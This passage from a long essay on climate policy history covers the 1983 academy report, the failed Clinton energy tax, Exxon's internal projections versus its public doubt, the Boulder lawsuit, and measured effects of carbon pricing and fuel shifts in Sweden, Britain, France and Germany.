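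Schelling wrote the chapter on possible responses, which compared cutting emissions with removing carbon dioxide from the air, deliberately altering the climate and adapting to the change. He wrote that although the problem arose with fuel, it was wrong to assume "that must also be where the solution lies". He argued that people had always coped with different climates, partly by moving. He also doubted that anyone could predict much about how people would live a century later.

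In its summary, the committee recommended research and monitoring. It saw reason for "caution, not panic" and advised against moving away from fossil fuels yet, because the next few years would be better spent improving knowledge. It accepted the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide but considered the lower half more likely, because the world had warmed so little in the previous hundred years. That inference now looks mistaken, because smoke particles had been hiding some of the warming by reflecting sunlight and the oceans had been delaying some of it.

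Waiting to learn more can be a sensible policy if knowledge improves quickly and waiting does little harm. Here knowledge improved slowly, at least on the most important question, which was how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. The IPCC still gave the likely range as 1.5 to 4.5°C in 2013 and narrowed it only in 2021, to 2.5 to 4°C. Waiting also did considerable harm, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, and about two thirds of all the carbon dioxide that people have ever released from fossil fuels has been released since 1983.

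### Did the committee play down the danger?

The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg let the economists' view prevail in the academy's volume, so its summary told readers not to worry much even though the scientists who wrote other chapters were more concerned. They also cite Weinberg's harsh review of the volume for the academy. Officials used the volume to argue against action. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, cited it to dismiss a more alarming EPA report, published a few days earlier, that expected 2°C of warming by about 2040.

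Nierenberg's son Nicolas answered them in 2010 with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel. They concluded from the committee's papers that its members, including Revelle, had discussed the summary and agreed to it, and that few scientists in 1983 were asking governments to restrict fossil fuels. Press had given similar advice six years earlier to Carter, a Democrat who worried far more about energy and the environment than Reagan did.

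The evidence fits honest uncertainty about the science better than concealment. The committee published the full range of warming estimates, the chance of an early doubling of carbon dioxide, and an estimate that the sea would rise by about 70 centimetres in a century. But its advice on fuel depended on judgements about costs and how easily later generations would adapt, which the science did not settle. The EPA was more worried, but it too had few effective policies to suggest. It calculated that a worldwide tax of 300 per cent on fossil fuels would delay 2°C of warming by only about five years, and that a ban on coal from 2000 would delay it by fifteen.

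### From Rio to Byrd-Hagel

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate he was 99 per cent certain that the world was warming, and said the cause was probably human. The IPCC began work the same year. At Rio de Janeiro in 1992 governments signed the UN climate convention, which commits them to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate. The convention asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but the United States had insisted that the target not be binding. American emissions in 2000 were more than a tenth above the 1990 level.

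President Bill Clinton proposed an energy tax in February 1993, mainly to reduce the budget deficit. It would have taxed fuels by their heat content, measured in British thermal units (BTU), with a higher rate for oil. Rotty's figures for the carbon in each fuel show how the tax would have worked as a carbon price.

| Energy source | Proposed tax per million BTU | Carbon dioxide per million BTU | Tax per tonne of carbon dioxide |
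|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25.7 cents | 93 kg | $2.80 |
| Natural gas | 25.7 cents | 53 kg | $4.90 |
| Oil | 59.9 cents | 70–80 kg | about $8 |
| Nuclear and hydroelectric power | 25.7 cents | none from fuel | – |

The energy tax that President Clinton proposed in 1993 would have taxed coal, the dirtiest fuel, the least per tonne, and would also have applied to power stations that burned nothing. Manufacturers and oil companies campaigned against it, and several industries won exemptions. It passed the House of Representatives by 219 votes to 213. In the Senate, David Boren, a Democrat from the oil state of Oklahoma, refused to support it, and his vote could decide the matter in the finance committee. Congress settled for a tax of 4.3 cents a gallon on motor fuel. Many House Democrats had cast an unpopular vote for a tax that never became law, and their party lost the House in 1994.

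In July 1997, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting limits for developing countries in the same period. Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska had introduced the resolution. That autumn an industry group spent about $13 million on advertisements with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it.

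The resolution's stated reason is free-riding. Motives are hard to infer from the unanimous vote, though, because senators who wanted no treaty voted with others, such as John Kerry, who said they wanted a stronger one. Byrd also represented a coal state, and his resolution would have protected its miners whether or not he worried about emissions in China.

### Scoring Exxon's projections

Exxon had its own climate scientists from the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers from Exxon and, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, ExxonMobil. They found 16 projections of future temperature, made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models that company scientists built or ran, usually with university researchers, and the other four were copied from outside work.

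Supran and colleagues compared each projection with what happened from its publication to 2019, or to its last year if that came sooner. They counted a projection as accurate if the difference between the projected and observed trends was small enough to be due to chance or to the uncertainty the scientists had stated. They also checked the warming for a given increase in greenhouse gases, because a good climate model can fail the first test if its users guessed future emissions wrongly. Some graphs contained several projections, for high and low emissions, so they repeated both tests counting each graph or table once.

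| Test | All projections | Each graph or table counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming for a given increase in greenhouse gases | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

A vague projection passes such a test more easily than a precise one. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's error with the error of a forecast of no warming:

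skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a forecast of no warming)

A projection's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a forecast of no warming. If the world warmed by 0.18°C a decade and a scientist had projected 0.24°C, the projection's error would be 0.06°C, compared with 0.18°C for a forecast of no warming, so its skill would be about 67 per cent. The 16 Exxon projections also averaged 67 per cent. The company's own models scored 72 to 75 per cent, and 18 projections by university and government scientists averaged 69 per cent. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, overestimated the warming, and on one of the two measures it did worse than a forecast of no warming.

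Exxon's scientists projected an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, and outside scientists projected an average of 0.19°C. So Exxon knew about as much as the government did. Much of what it knew was already public, since several of the projections appeared in scientific journals and anyone could buy the academy's reports.

### What the company told the public

Exxon's public statements differed greatly from its research. In 1988 an internal public affairs memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

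| Question | What the company's scientists reported | What the company or its head said later |
|---|---|---|
| Is an ice age coming? | 1977: James Black showed managers a graph in which carbon dioxide made the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | 1997: Lee Raymond, the head of Exxon, recalled that some who now warned of warming had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |
| When will human-caused warming be detectable? | 1979–85: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limited any judgement of the human role in recent change |
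| Can models tell 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide from 600? | 1982: the higher level would be 1.3°C hotter | 2015: Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, said the models were "not that good" |

Raymond's remark about the ice age had some truth in it, since about one in seven papers on the subject between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling. But Black had told Exxon's managers to expect warming. In 1995, within the period Exxon's scientists had forecast, the IPCC announced that it had detected a human influence on temperature.

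In an earlier study, from 2017, Supran and Oreskes found that about four fifths of the company's internal documents accepted that people were warming the climate, while about four fifths of its newspaper advertisements on the subject expressed doubt. ExxonMobil replied that the two researchers had chosen documents selectively and treated separate companies as one. Many of the advertisements were Mobil's, from before the merger, while the early research was Exxon's. That is a fair objection to the charge that the same people knew one thing and said another, but it doesn't apply to the statements that Raymond and Tillerson made while running a company that had done the research.

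The company responded to the 2023 study by saying that people who claim "Exxon knew" have reached the wrong conclusions. It also points out, correctly, that its scientists published their work and took part in the IPCC's reports, but few of the newspaper readers and senators who saw the advertisements would have read those papers. Two of the study's three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies. The projections and temperature records are public, so anyone who distrusts the researchers can check their scores.

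### Other industries, and the limits of the files

Companies other than Exxon also had early warnings. In 1959 the physicist Edward Teller told a conference for the oil industry's centenary that burning the industry's products could melt the ice caps. Days after the 1965 White House report appeared, Frank Ikard, president of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, described the report's warning to members. A coal industry researcher discussed the risk in a mining magazine in 1966, and the French oil company Total published an article on it in its own magazine in 1971. Supran and colleagues also cite evidence that electric utilities, General Motors and Ford knew of the risk by the 1970s, and Shell by the 1980s.

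These cases are weaker than Exxon's, because hearing a speech or printing an article shows less knowledge than running a climate model and briefing the board on it. The documents also rarely show which executives paid attention. Exxon may look best informed partly because journalists, campaigners and the company itself have made more of its files public. A firm whose files remain closed may have known as much.

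The reasons people give in writing may also differ from their real ones. Schlesinger's memo doesn't show whether he sincerely thought the science too uncertain or was protecting a coal plan he had helped to write. Company documents are stronger evidence of motive when the writers expected nobody outside to read them, as with the 1988 memo.

Archives can't show what would have happened if the warnings had been louder or the companies more honest. DuPont backed limits on CFCs, but it had replacements to sell, and in 1982 Exxon had nothing that could replace petrol. Public doubt was also far from complete. The Senate voted 95 to 0 in a year when almost half of Americans thought climate change had already begun. The campaigns probably reduced support for climate policy, but the documents aren't enough to estimate by how much.

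### The record in court

In 2018, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor over local climate damage. Colorado's highest court allowed the case to continue in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026 and has yet to rule. Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar cases proceed (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

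Exxon and Suncor argue that only federal law can deal with emissions that cross state borders. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several justices doubted their broadest argument, that the Constitution itself bars such suits. The companies also say that the Clean Air Act overrides state law here, although the EPA now says it has no authority over greenhouse gases. In a brief, they warned that juries would end up making energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*.

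Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions. The companies' files are central evidence in a deception case but almost irrelevant in a pollution case. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that Boulder alleged deception, as in the suits against tobacco and opioid makers, but said its theory of harm seemed to depend on excessive emissions.

So far in 2025 and 2026, no American court has ruled on the documents themselves. Judges in New Jersey and South Carolina dismissed similar suits in 2025 on legal grounds, without a trial. In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies (formerly Total) had misled consumers, but that case was about recent advertising of its climate goals.

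The closest thing to a court test was a 2019 trial in which New York's attorney general accused ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The judge found that the state had not proved its case, but said he was not absolving the company of responsibility for climate change. ExxonMobil has cited the ruling in its defence, but the trial was about accounting and did not decide whether the company had misled the public about the science.

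The Supreme Court may decide that it cannot hear Boulder's case until the Colorado courts have finished with it, or the justices may split 4 to 4. Either result would send the case back to state court, where Boulder could demand more of the companies' files. Boulder would then have to prove that the deception caused some of the damage, and a jury would have to estimate how much fuel people would have burned if the companies had been honest.

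## Natural experiments: places that priced carbon or changed fuel

Economists who study carbon taxes must estimate how much fuel a country would have burned without the tax. A jury in the Boulder case must also estimate something that never happened, but the economists' task is easier because they have fuel-use records from countries that had no such tax.

### Sweden and a synthetic Sweden

Sweden's Social Democrats proposed a carbon tax in 1988, citing the threat of climate change, and began charging it in 1991 at about $30 a tonne. Sweden had already put a 25 per cent value-added tax on petrol and diesel in 1990. Later governments raised the carbon tax to $44 by 2000 and $109 by 2004. From 1993 a Conservative-led government, worried about exports, charged industry only a quarter of the general rate. Power stations paid nothing, which made little difference because Sweden generated nearly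 all its electricity from hydropower and nuclear power.

Swedish drivers paid the full carbon tax, so Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, measured its effect on transport, which produced close to 40 per cent of Sweden's carbon dioxide. Comparing emissions before and after the tax would be misleading because incomes, car ownership and oil prices also changed. Comparing Sweden with the average of other rich countries would be misleading too, because its transport emissions had grown twice as fast as that average during the 1980s.

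Andersson instead built a "synthetic Sweden", a weighted blend of countries that together had behaved like Sweden before 1990. An earlier version, *Cars, carbon taxes and CO2 emissions* (2017), explains the steps. Andersson started with 24 other rich countries and dropped ten. Some of these had taxed carbon in transport or changed their fuel taxes a lot, and Austria and Luxembourg sold much of their fuel to foreign drivers. A computer then searched for the weights that made the remaining 14 match Sweden most closely on income, cars, petrol use, city dwelling and past emissions. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to one. Eight of the countries got a weight of zero or almost zero, which left

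synthetic Sweden = 0.38 × Denmark + 0.20 × Belgium + 0.18 × New Zealand + 0.09 × Greece + 0.09 × United States + 0.06 × Switzerland

From 1960 to 1989, the blend's transport emissions per person differed from Sweden's by less than 2 per cent on average. They diverged after 1990, and by 2005 the blend emitted about 2.8 tonnes per person, compared with about 2.45 in Sweden. From 1990 to 2005 as a whole, Sweden's transport emissions were 10.9 per cent lower than the blend's.

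That figure includes the value-added tax. To isolate the carbon tax's effect, Andersson studied petrol sales from 1970 to 2011 and found that drivers cut back about three times as much when the carbon tax rose as when the price of petrol rose by the same amount. This implies that the carbon tax alone cut transport emissions by 6.3 per cent, or roughly 2.5 per cent of the country's total. Yu repeated the work with a stricter choice of comparison countries and got 7.7 per cent. Drivers may respond more to a tax because it is in the news or because they expect it to last. Other researchers have suggested that people resent driving less while their neighbours don't, and that a tax on everyone removes this grievance.

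To check the result, Andersson reran the analysis as if the tax had begun in 1970 or in 1980, and no gap opened. Andersson also reran it as if each comparison country had introduced the tax. The method could reproduce the past of nine of these countries reasonably well, and none of the nine showed as large a gap as Sweden. If the tax had no effect, Sweden would have about a one in ten chance of showing the largest gap, which is the strongest result a test with ten countries can give. Sweden's deep recession of the early 1990s probably cut driving as well, but the gap was still large in 2005, long after the economy had recovered.

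### Britain's extra carbon price

Power stations across the European Union have needed permits for their carbon dioxide since 2005, but by 2013 the permits were very cheap. The British government doubted that cheap permits would be enough to meet the binding emissions targets in its Climate Change Act of 2008. In April 2013 it added a tax, the Carbon Price Support, on the fuel that power stations in Great Britain burned. The rate started at about £5 a tonne of carbon dioxide and reached £18 in 2015, and the government froze it at that level after businesses complained. In 2016 British generators paid about five times as much for carbon as their continental rivals.

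Coal emits about 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of electricity and gas about 0.4. A tax of £18 a tonne therefore adds about £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and £7 to one from gas. Where coal power had been a few pounds cheaper, gas power was now cheaper and was sold instead.

In *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, Leroutier (2022) estimated what British power stations would have emitted without Britain's carbon tax, using a blend of other EU countries that had the same permits and air pollution rules. Between 2013 and 2017, actual emissions were on average 20 to 26 per cent lower per year than this estimate. Leroutier's 2021 working paper puts the total saving at 143 to 191 million tonnes. The lower figure allows for subsidies that began around the same time and for emissions that may have moved abroad. About a third of the saving came from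 plants that stayed open but ran less or burned gas instead of coal, and another third from the closure of several dirty plants. The rest came from plants that European air rules had already put at risk and that the tax helped to close.

Two other teams that Leroutier cites found much smaller savings, of 26 million tonnes up to 2016 and 39 million up to 2015. They counted only short-run effects, and plant closures take longer.

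Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* recounts that coal had been declining for decades before the tax. It made 65 per cent of Britain's electricity in 1990 and 32 per cent in 2000, because of rules against acid rain and because newly privatised firms found gas cheaper. Its share then recovered to nearly 40 per cent in 2012 before falling to 9 per cent in 2016. Limits on sulphur and other pollutants had led the owners of many old plants to accept closure by 2015 instead of paying for filters. Demand for electricity was also falling. Electric Insights' *The UK leads the world in phasing out coal power* (2024) also cites the contracts that have helped to build 30 gigawatts of renewable capacity since 2014. The think tank E3G, which campaigned for the closures, concedes in *Insights from the UK coal phase out experience* that the forces behind them "were not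 pre-planned".

Britain had not opened a new coal station since the 1980s. A company planned one at Kingsnorth in Kent, where protesters climbed a chimney in 2007, but gave up the plan in 2010. The United States and Germany built many new coal plants around that time and still burn coal in them. Britain also had few miners left to object, since their number had fallen from more than 700,000 in the 1950s to under 50,000 by 1990. In 2015 the government announced that coal power would end by 2025. The last station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, finished its final shift on 30 September 2024 with 170 employees left, according to ABC News.

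### What carbon prices have achieved elsewhere

Only a few studies have measured the effects of the Swedish and British taxes, while far more have examined China's pilot permit markets. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) looked for every study that had measured the effects of a carbon price after its introduction. They screened 16,748 articles, kept 80, and converted the results to the percentage reduction in emissions compared with what they would have been without the carbon price.

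Of the 21 schemes in those studies, 17 clearly cut emissions, by between 5 and 21 per cent. The average cut across all the schemes was 10.4 per cent. Because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the studies large enough to detect a modest effect. The range fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and the average to 6.8 per cent.

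| Scheme | Average price per tonne in the years studied | Cut in emissions, before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in north-eastern US states | $3 | 21% |
| Chinese pilot markets | under $8 | 13% |
| European Union permit market | $20 | 7% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5% |

The schemes with the lowest carbon prices seem to have cut emissions the most. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think this is due to differences between the places, not the prices. Chinese factories had cheap ways to save coal that European ones had already used up. The American states started charging for carbon just as shale gas became abundant, which made it easy to switch away from coal. Within one country, a higher price should still bring larger cuts, but few governments had changed their prices enough for the effect to be measured.

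Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats (2025) studied records from 121 countries between 1971 and 2016 in *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions*. They estimated that an extra $10 a tonne on a carbon tax cut a country's emissions per person by 1.3 per cent at first and by 4.6 per cent in the long run. If the long-run effect held at any price, a tax of $190 a tonne, the EPA's estimate of the harm from a tonne of CO2, would cut emissions per person by about 59 per cent (1 − 0.954¹⁹). The real effect would probably be smaller, because no country in the records charged that much and later cuts are harder than the first ones.

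The steep price rise in the European market after 2018 provides a better test. The market covers combustion plants above 20 megawatts but not smaller ones. Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions*, matched 1,101 plants inside the market with 1,806 similar plants outside it in France, Britain, the Netherlands and Norway. The plants inside the market emitted 12 per cent less than their matches in 2008–12, 18 per cent less in 2013–20 and 41 per cent less in 2021–23. The last figure is based on three unusual years, and its plausible range is about 21 to 57 per cent. IÉSEG's *Has the European carbon market really reduced emissions from the electricity sector?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for electricity, with no net effect at first and significant cuts later.

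Bogachev and Venmans estimate that Europe's carbon market, its main climate policy, cut emissions by about 4 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2023. They extrapolated from a sample of mostly small plants to all the plants in the market, although the larger plants in the sample cut more. The estimated total is only a little over a tenth of what the world now emits from fossil fuels in a single year.

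The political scientist Jessica Green was more pessimistic in a 2021 review, estimating that most carbon prices cut emissions by between 0 and 2 per cent a year. Much of the difference may come from her use of annual figures. A scheme that cuts emissions by an extra 1 per cent every year has cut them by nearly 10 per cent after ten years, close to the average that Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found before their correction.

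### France after the oil shock

France made the fastest large cut in fossil-fuelled electricity for reasons other than climate. In 1973 oil generated about 40 per cent of its electricity and nuclear power about 8 per cent. That October, Arab oil producers cut their exports, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. On 6 March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a programme of nuclear power stations. Its stated aim was energy independence, as France had almost no oil and a shrinking supply of coal.

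The French state owned the electricity company, Électricité de France, and parliament did not vote on the plan. The company built reactors to a few standard designs and connected about fifty of them to the grid between 1977 and 1990, by which time nuclear power made about three quarters of the country's electricity. The programme met fierce opposition, and a protester died at a demonstration against a reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977.

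France's carbon dioxide emissions fell by roughly a quarter between 1979 and 1988. By Kohlscheen and colleagues' long-run estimate, a similar cut would take a carbon tax of about $60 a tonne. Nuclear reactors caused only part of the fall, because high oil prices and the decline of heavy industry also reduced emissions. When France introduced a carbon tax, forty years after Messmer's announcement, its electricity already produced little carbon, so people with cars and boilers paid the tax.

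### How wind and solar became cheap

The Austrian researcher Arnulf Grubler found that France's later nuclear reactors cost more to build than its earlier ones. Solar panels, by contrast, have fallen in price by about 20 per cent each time the world's total solar capacity has doubled. Capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 2,000 in 2024, which is eleven doublings. At that rate, the price would have fallen by about 91 per cent (1 − 0.8¹¹), and the actual fall was slightly larger. Electricity from new onshore wind farms became about 70 per cent cheaper between 2010 and 2024, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency.

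Buyers had to pay for those early doublings while the panels were still expensive, and governments gave them various reasons to do so. Japan began a solar research programme in 1974 to reduce its dependence on oil. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed owners of wind turbines and solar panels a fixed price for their power for twenty years. The law named climate protection as an aim, but its supporters also wanted to replace nuclear power and create jobs. Chinese firms then built huge factories to supply the German market, with help from local governments that wanted exports.

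Germans paid for renewable power through a surcharge on electricity, which peaked in 2017 at about 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours paid about €240 that year. A French couple burning 1,400 litres of petrol would have paid less, €161, under the €50 carbon tax that most people in Douenne and Fabre's survey rejected. Yet the German surcharge never provoked protests like those of the yellow vests. It started small and rose over many years, and more than a million German homes and farms had solar panels that earned money from it.

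The German case is also hard to explain by free-riding, because much of the benefit went to people in other countries, who now buy solar panels at a price that German households helped bring down. A government interested only in its own share of the climate benefit would have spent far less. One that hoped to own the new industry might have spent as much, though most of the factories eventually went to China.

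### How long fuel shifts take

Old fuels usually took much longer to give way. The economic historian Roger Fouquet studied fourteen changes of fuel or technology in Britain, in heating, power, transport and lighting, mostly between 1500 and 1920. They took more than a century on average to go from invention to dominance, and the main period of spread took nearly fifty years. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil found that coal took about sixty years to grow from 5 per cent of the world's energy to half of it, a share that neither oil nor gas has ever reached.

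| Change | Share of electricity | Years | Main motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, nuclear power | 8% (1973) to about 75% (1990) | 17 | Security after the oil shock |
| Britain, coal's first fall | 65% (1990) to 32% (2000) | 10 | Cheaper gas, rules against acid rain |
| Ontario, end of coal | about 25% (2003) to none (2014) | 11 | Smog and health |
| Britain, end of coal | nearly 40% (2012) to none (2024) | 12 | Climate targets, air pollution rules |
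| Germany, renewables | about 6% (2000) to about 54% (2024) | 24 | Climate, replacing nuclear power, jobs |

These modern shifts are quicker partly because all five are in electricity, where a few companies can change the power stations and nobody has to buy a new lamp. Replacing a nation's cars or boilers takes millions of separate decisions, as the British councils found when they tried to replace coal fires.

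Governments also pushed these changes, whereas in the cases Fouquet studied, people moved to a new fuel because it was cheaper or did the job better. Early buyers paid extra for the improvement while the technology matured. A low-carbon fuel offers its buyer no such improvement, because everyone shares the climate benefit. Fouquet therefore expected the move to low-carbon energy to be very slow unless governments protected the early markets, much as the German government had begun to do.

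### Do new fuels only add to old ones?

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz doubts that the world has ever been through an energy transition. In *More and More and More* (2024) he argues that each new energy source has added to the old ones and often increased the demand for them. Coal miners needed timber to hold up their tunnels, and by the early twentieth century British mines used about as much wood each year as the whole country had burned in the 1750s. Oil needs steel for wells, pipes and cars, and steelmakers use coal.

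Britain's decline in coal use hardly shows in world totals. The International Energy Agency counted about 8.8 billion tonnes of coal use in 2024, a record at the time, and *Hormuz-krisen sender globale utslipp ned i 2026* (Øvrebø 2026) reports that emissions from coal were still rising in 2026. Britain burned 221 million tonnes at its peak in 1956, which would be about 2.5 per cent of the 2024 world total. Part of the decline was coal use moving abroad, because Britain now imports goods that other countries make with coal. At Drax in Yorkshire, once Britain's largest coal station, four of the six units now burn wood pellets, mostly from North America.

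Still, national declines are real. In 2024 Britain was on course to use less coal than in any year since the 1600s, and emissions from everything Britons consume, including imports, have also fallen, though by less. A fuel can also shrink worldwide in one of its uses. Oil generated about a quarter of the world's electricity in 1973 and generates less than 3 per cent now, and the amount it generates has roughly halved. But the world went on to burn far more oil in cars and planes, which is Fressoz's point.

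A new energy source replaces an old one only if its output grows by more than total demand does. Low-carbon sources made about 40 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, so if demand grows by 3 per cent a year, they must grow by more than 7.5 per cent a year (3 ÷ 0.40) before fossil generation falls. The required rate drops as their share rises, and at 60 per cent it would be 5 per cent a year. Fressoz's history describes centuries in which new sources had small shares, demand grew fast and no government was trying to burn less of any fuel. It is a good reason to distrust forecasts that cheap solar power will end coal by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when governments also tax coal or close coal power stations.

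### What moved the places that acted

Countries did not adopt carbon taxes at random. Sweden had clean electricity and almost no oil or coal industry, so a carbon tax cost the country little and few people had a strong reason to oppose it. By 2013 Britain had spare gas plants and hardly any miners. A synthetic control can match a country's income and past emissions but not its politics. The cuts of 6 or 20 per cent that a tax achieved in these places are therefore an uncertain guide to what it would do in Poland or Texas. The effect could be smaller or larger there, since coal-heavy places have more opposition but also more cheap cuts to make, as the Chinese markets suggest.

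The evidence is also skewed towards schemes that survived. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found larger effects in studies that covered more years, perhaps partly because unpopular schemes such as Australia's ended early. They found evaluations for only 20 of the 73 schemes in force in 2023, and rated almost half the studies as having a medium or high risk of bias.

With those allowances, it is fairly safe to say that carbon pricing reduces emissions, though only modestly at past prices. The reductions were 5 to 20 per cent in the sectors covered, while stopping the warming requires net emissions close to zero. The European results since 2021 are the best sign that higher prices can cut emissions much further.

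Concern about distant harm was a main stated motive for Sweden's carbon tax, the European carbon market and Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act, so it can move governments. In each case, though, governments kept the visible cost down. Sweden spared its industry, European governments gave most permits away at first, and Britain's tax fell on power companies and reached households only through their electricity bills. Where places changed fuel quickly and on a large scale, security, price or clean air usually mattered at least as much as concern about distant harm.

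Britain's 2026 budget followed the same order of priorities. The chancellor, John Healey, said that cheaper energy now came "first and foremost" and that the government remained committed to net zero by 2050, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026). He presented clean power as the way to lower bills after fossil fuel prices rose by 83 per cent in a year. The budget also extended a cut in fuel duty and took £1 billion from a home upgrade programme.

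War in the Middle East caused that rise, and it has also cut emissions. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of about 0.4 per cent, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Shah's *Fossil Fuel Emissions Are Expected to Decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to the war and to the growth of solar and wind power. The Jerusalem Post's *Global fossil fuel emissions to fall 0.4% in 2026 amid US-Iran war* reports that it would be the first fall since 2020 and that researchers think it is unlikely to last. After the oil shock of 1979, Sweden's transport emissions fell for a few years, then grew quickly as oil became cheap again. France built nuclear reactors in those years, and it did not return to oil-fired power stations when oil became cheap.
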